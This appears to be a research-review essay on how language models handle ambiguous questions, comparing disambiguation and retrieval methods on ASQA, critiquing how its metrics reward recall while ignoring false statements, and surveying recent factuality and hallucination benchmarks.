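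Their system, DIVA, prompts a language model to identify which part of the question is ambiguous and write out the possible readings. For "Who played the Weasley brothers in Harry Potter?", the model would write a separate question for each brother. DIVA then selects passages for all the readings and checks whether they contain the answers. If the passages are useless, the model answers from memory. DIVA was about 1.5 to 3 times faster than Tree of Clarifications, which needed an average of 5.5 rounds of exploration per question.

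Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation*, object that a model relying on memory may suggest interpretations that do not fit the documents. "What is HP" could refer to Hewlett-Packard, horsepower or Harry Potter, but a company's internal files may never mention Harry Potter, so searching for that meaning wastes time and brings in irrelevant passages. Their system, VERDICT, searches once with a broadened version of the question. For each passage, a language model then tries to write an interpretation of the question that the passage answers. The system groups similar results and keeps one from each group.

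On ASQA, VERDICT scored an average of 23% higher than the strongest competing system on a measure that counts a reading only if a passage supports its answer. That measure favors VERDICT's approach, because a correct reading from memory gets no credit without a supporting passage. The better choice depends on the purpose. A company searching its own files needs only the readings those files can answer, whereas a general assistant should also mention a common meaning that its search missed.

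### Rewriting the question

In *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to rewrite a question before another model answers it from memory. They generated up to 100 rewrites of each training question, had a model answer them, scored the answers automatically, and trained the rewriter to prefer wordings that had led to better answers. The rewriter produces one clearer question, whereas query refinement produces a list of readings.

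The rewriter worked better after training. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the untrained rewriter lowered the overall scores of five of the six answering models. The trained rewriter raised all six scores, though three rose by only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains were larger on a set of only 50 medical questions, where GPT-4o's score for covering the required facts rose from 0.52 to 0.63. Chen and colleagues did not use ASQA.

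*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) rewrites questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, and reports that performance doubled. Its rewriter also receives background text that does not contain the answer, so some of the benefit may come from information that the original question lacked.

### ASQA scores in 2025 and 2026

Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MARCH*, tested three more recent models on ASQA. Their own system, CLARION, first rewrites an ambiguous question into several clear ones and then searches for an answer to each, in up to five rounds. The table gives Disambig-F1:

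| Model | From memory | One search | CLARION without rewriting | Full CLARION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 36.6 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.8 | 39.3 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.6 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 48.0 |

Writing out the readings still helped these models, by nearly 8 points for Qwen3 and about 2 for the other two. But on the harder questions that Park and colleagues wrote for their own benchmark, Qwen3 took about 9 seconds per question with CLARION, compared with 5 without the rewriting step. With all three models, DIVA did worse on ASQA than a single ordinary search, although In and colleagues had found it better than earlier retrieval methods.

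Scores from different papers are harder to compare. Park and colleagues report that Qwen3's answers after one search contained 83% of the correct short answers. *Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 38% for Qwen2.5-72B with ordinary retrieval. A better model is unlikely to explain all of that difference. The two groups may also have used different questions or allowed answers of different lengths.

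Disco-RAG also plans before it writes, but it bases the plan on how the retrieved statements relate to each other. For example, one passage may link vitamin D to fewer cases of flu while another reports no overall effect, because the first result applies only to people with a deficiency. With Llama 3.3 70B, the method raised ROUGE-L on ASQA from 37.2 to 42.3. Its best DR was 33.2, and Tree of Clarifications still has the highest DR that Liu and colleagues list for any system, at 36.6.

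In a separate test of planning on a benchmark of long documents, adding an ordinary plan to standard retrieval raised the score from 49.3 to at most 51.4, while the full method reached 62.1. Most of the gain therefore came from analyzing the documents.

Retrieval now matters less for the strongest models. On questions from AmbigQA, Su and Cardie found that retrieved passages raised the accuracy of smaller models by 15 to 30 percentage points but that of leading models by only 2 to 8. Even with passages, the best models did worse on ambiguous questions, answering about 60% of them correctly compared with more than 70% of the unambiguous ones.

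## Whether the answers were true

Amplayo and colleagues measured only the answers' wording and whether they contained the expected content, which they tested with Disambig-F1 on ASQA and QAEval on AQuAMuSe. They did not check each statement against a reliable source, so an answer could contain everything the dataset expected and still include false statements.

### False statements that cost little

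Suppose a 60-word paragraph about "Who directed Scarface?" correctly names both directors, Hawks and De Palma. If the gold answer also has 60 words and the two texts share a sequence of 24, ROUGE-L is 40, Disambig-F1 is 100 and DR is 63.2. Now add a 12-word sentence that credits an invented director with a 1957 version, which does not exist. ASQA has no question about a 1957 film, so Disambig-F1 stays at 100 as long as RoBERTa still finds Hawks and De Palma. ROUGE-L falls because the answer is longer but matches no more of the gold answer:

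$$\text{ROUGE-L} = 100 \times \frac{2 \times 24}{60 + 72} \approx 36.4$$

DR drops only to about 60.3. A true 12-word sentence about the music would lower DR just as much if the gold answer did not mention the music.

When Stelmakh and colleagues introduced ASQA, they warned that Disambig-F1 measures only recall, the share of the required information that an answer contains. They expected invented interpretations of a question to lower the scores indirectly, either through ROUGE-L or because the extra names and dates would make RoBERTa less accurate.

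In one of the paper's examples, T5's answer about the St. Petersburg mayoral race named the wrong winner for 2017 and described a 2016 election that never took place. ASQA's questions cover the elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017, so none of them tests the claim about 2016. The near-perfect correlation between Disambig-F1 and human judgment does not show that such untested claims are true, because the judges also counted how many of the listed readings each paragraph answered.

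Some tests of short answers are stricter. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 factual questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) instruct the grading model to reject "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as the names of Barack Obama's children. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one does not count as an attempt, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. On ASQA, an extra guess can raise Disambig-F1 if it is right and is barely penalized if it is wrong. But ASQA could not adopt the stricter rule unchanged, because its lists of readings are incomplete and some of the extra answers are correct.

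### Correct answers that lose points

Sometimes the exemplars led PaLM to split a question in a plausible way that differed from ASQA's. For "What do you call animals live in water?", the gold answer distinguishes aquatic animals in general from marine animals, which live in salt water. PaLM instead sorted the animals by whether they have gills or lungs. Its answer scored 20.2 on ROUGE-L, while a T5 answer that followed the gold split scored 45.0.

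To find out how much such differences mattered, Amplayo and colleagues put ASQA's own readings in the prompt as a list of unambiguous questions, so the model had to write only the short answers and the paragraph. DR rose from 29.6 to 38.4. The 29.6 comes from their preprint. The final version's table gives 31.1 for the same method because its ROUGE-L scores are higher.

The 8.8-point increase does not show how many good answers had lost points unfairly. PaLM may have found a different valid reading in some cases and missed a reading altogether in others. The supplied questions also contain facts that the model might not have recalled. For example, "Who directed the 1983 film Scarface?" reveals that a Scarface film came out in 1983.

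Amplayo and colleagues also identified a bias in how the gold answers are written. The same annotators wrote the answers for all parts of ASQA, using the same template. A model trained on thousands of these answers can learn their format and score higher on ROUGE-L, while a model given only a few exemplars has less chance to learn it.

Amplayo and colleagues give the example "Who landed the first 900 on a skateboard?" (A 900 is a spin of two and a half turns.) PaLM and T5 both named Tony Hawk and Danny Way, but T5 scored 80.0 on ROUGE-L and PaLM scored 45.6. The researchers considered PaLM's answer more concise and arguably more readable. T5 also added two sentences about a later skateboarder who was not the first to land the trick.

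Format probably doesn't fully explain this case. PaLM had no passage to copy from, whereas T5's first three sentences match the gold answer word for word, which suggests that T5 and the annotator used the same Wikipedia passage.

### What the human judges compared

Three expert annotators compared answers from three systems on 50 randomly chosen questions. For each question, they marked any answer with fluency errors, then picked the best and worst answers on two criteria, how well the answer handled the question's different meanings and how closely it matched the gold answer. A system's score on each criterion is the share of times it was best minus the share of times it was worst.

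| System | Share of fluent answers | Handling of different meanings | Similarity to the gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, tuned on the full training set | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| PaLM 540B, tuned on 100 exemplars | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| T5-Large, five retrieved passages | 0.80 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

The fully tuned PaLM handled different meanings significantly better than T5, although their DR scores were almost level. This supports the argument that ASQA's interpretations are not the only sensible ones and that people sometimes prefer others. The systems did not differ significantly in fluency or in similarity to the gold answers.

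The study provides much less evidence about whether the answers were true. When annotators chose the answer that best handled the different meanings, their instructions read, "You are not required to check for correctness at this stage." They judged whether the answers matched what they would want to know. For the other criterion, they compared each answer only with the gold answer, so a correct reading that differed from the gold answer could count against a system.

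Amplayo and colleagues asked the annotators to check answers on the internet, but they found this difficult even for a single example. The paper lists the lack of such a check as one of its two main limitations. It recommends that future evaluations compare answers with trustworthy sources instead of with one reference text.

The study also cannot show whether refinement made the answers better. Both PaLM systems used prompt tuning, and annotators did not compare answers written with and without refinement.

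### Errors in the published examples

The paper prints a few complete answers, and several contain factual errors. The sample form for annotators has three answers to "What family does paris belong to in romeo and juliet?" According to the gold answer, Paris belongs to the family of Prince Escalus, the ruler of Verona. None of the three answers gives that as his family:

- One describes the Capulets and does not mention Paris.
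- One calls Paris both Juliet's suitor and the patriarch of her family.
- One says that Paris is a Capulet and also a Montague, which puts him on both sides of the play's central feud.

The form does not show which system wrote which answer. The third looks like a good response to an ambiguous question, with one answer for each of two interpretations. An annotator who did not know the play and did not have to check it might have preferred that response.

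PaLM's answer about animals in water has similar problems. It defines fish as aquatic animals with gills, marine mammals as those with lungs, and amphibians as those with both. All three definitions are wrong, since crabs have gills, sea turtles have lungs, and most amphibians lose their gills as they mature. Amplayo and colleagues nevertheless present it as a correct alternative to the gold answer.

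PaLM's skateboarding answer gives 1990 as the date of Danny Way's 900, whereas the gold answer gives 1989. It also describes Way as Australian, although he is American. The expected short answers are the two skateboarders' names, so neither detail would directly affect Disambig-F1.

The answers about animals and skateboarding came from the PaLM system tuned on the full training set, not from the five-exemplar prompts. A few examples are also not enough to estimate an error rate. But the errors were easy to overlook, since the researchers chose these two answers to show PaLM doing well.

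### Why a refinement is not a check

The model draws on the same memory for the query refinement and the answer. If that memory wrongly has Way landing the trick in 1990, the model can write "first on video: Danny Way, 1990" in the refinement and repeat the date in the answer. No step checks the refinement against a source or prompts the model to reconsider it. ASQA also pairs every reading of a question with an answer, so no exemplar shows a reading left blank because the answer is unknown.

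Models sometimes repeat their own mistakes. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations and asked them to cite sources. Depending on the model and subject, 3 to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. A refinement and its paragraph are much closer together than two turns of a conversation, and the exemplars teach the model to carry the facts over.

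Writing facts down first could still make an answer more accurate, if a model recalls them better one at a time than while composing a paragraph. The closest test comes from Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, who had models write encyclopedia articles from memory. In one experiment with 500 articles, GPT-5-mini either wrote each article directly or first produced a fact sheet about the subject. Another model then checked claims from the articles against outside sources:

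| Method | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article written directly | 89.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Fact sheet first | 93.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

The fact sheet helped a little, but it included only facts the model had given a confidence of at least 0.75. Query refinement has no such filter, so the result makes it plausible that refinement reduces errors but does not show that it does.

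*Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a method for training models to check their answers explicitly. The model answers a question, writes and answers a second question that tests the first answer, and judges whether the two answers agree. It then either gives the answer or declines. This reduced hallucination rates by 9.7 to 53.3%, while recall fell by 0.4 to 5.7%. The check uses no outside source, so a model that is consistently wrong can still pass it.

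### How accurate newer models are from memory

Dipanjan Das, who co-wrote the query refinement paper, later helped create SimpleQA Verified and one of the tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025). Both measure how accurately models answer factual questions without searching. These tests and the others below use different models and questions from the 2023 paper, and none tests query refinement. They show how far readers today should trust closed-book answers in general.

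The closed-book part of FACTS has 2,104 questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Each has one short answer that appears in Wikipedia. The table shows results for five models, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns:

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22% |
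| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 56% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16% |

Knowing more and making fewer false statements are different abilities. GPT-5 mini knew far less than Gemini 3 Pro but gave fewer wrong answers, because it declined to answer about two-thirds of the questions. GPT-5 and o3 got about the same number right, but o3 guessed and erred more often. Some tests now account for this difference. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, penalizes a wrong guess more than a refusal to answer.

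The error rates in the table are higher than they would be for ordinary questions because Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five other models had all failed to answer correctly. Scores are also rising quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified went from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have since replaced both. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools answer nearly all of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly.

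Short answers are easy to grade, but a model's accuracy on them may not predict how accurate its paragraphs will be. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the original SimpleQA, leaves open whether progress on short answers carries over to long ones. To test long answers directly, researchers split them into individual claims and look for evidence on each.

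Saeed and Razniewski checked claims from part of a collection of about a million articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. The model began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects it had linked to, and so on. For each article they checked, a program extracted up to ten claims and searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's wording could not influence the results. In a random sample of subjects with Wikipedia pages, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and was insufficient for the other 30.5%.

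A second paper on the collection, *LLMPEDIA* by Saeed and Razniewski (2026), shows how the results changed with distance from the first article:

| Links from the first article | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Few claims contradicted the evidence, however obscure the subject, but the share that no source could confirm grew as the subjects became more obscure. Some of those claims may be true details that Wikipedia omits, and others may be made up. A reader trying to verify them would face the same difficulty as the annotators in the query refinement study.

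Fan and colleagues found much higher failure rates on specialized questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. Outside programming, a claim counted as a hallucination if the model's citation was wrong or the cited source did not support the claim, so a true statement with a bad citation failed, and the figures overstate how much was false. Fan and colleagues also note that GPT-5 models without browsing had a hallucination rate of only about 1% on LongFact, an earlier test of long answers about well-documented topics.

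Models can make errors even when summarizing a document they have been given. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 ranking of how faithfully models do this. Hallucination rates for the latest models from four major developers, including OpenAI and Google, ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

Ambiguous questions may be especially risky for a model working from memory, because they often could refer to either a famous subject or an obscure one. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but little-known ones. The models declined more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was real, perhaps because they had seen just enough about it in training to attempt an answer. "When did bat out of hell come out?" could refer to the famous 1977 album or to the 1966 television series, which few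 people remember. Prompting a model to give both dates produces a fuller answer if it knows them, but encourages it to guess if it doesn't.
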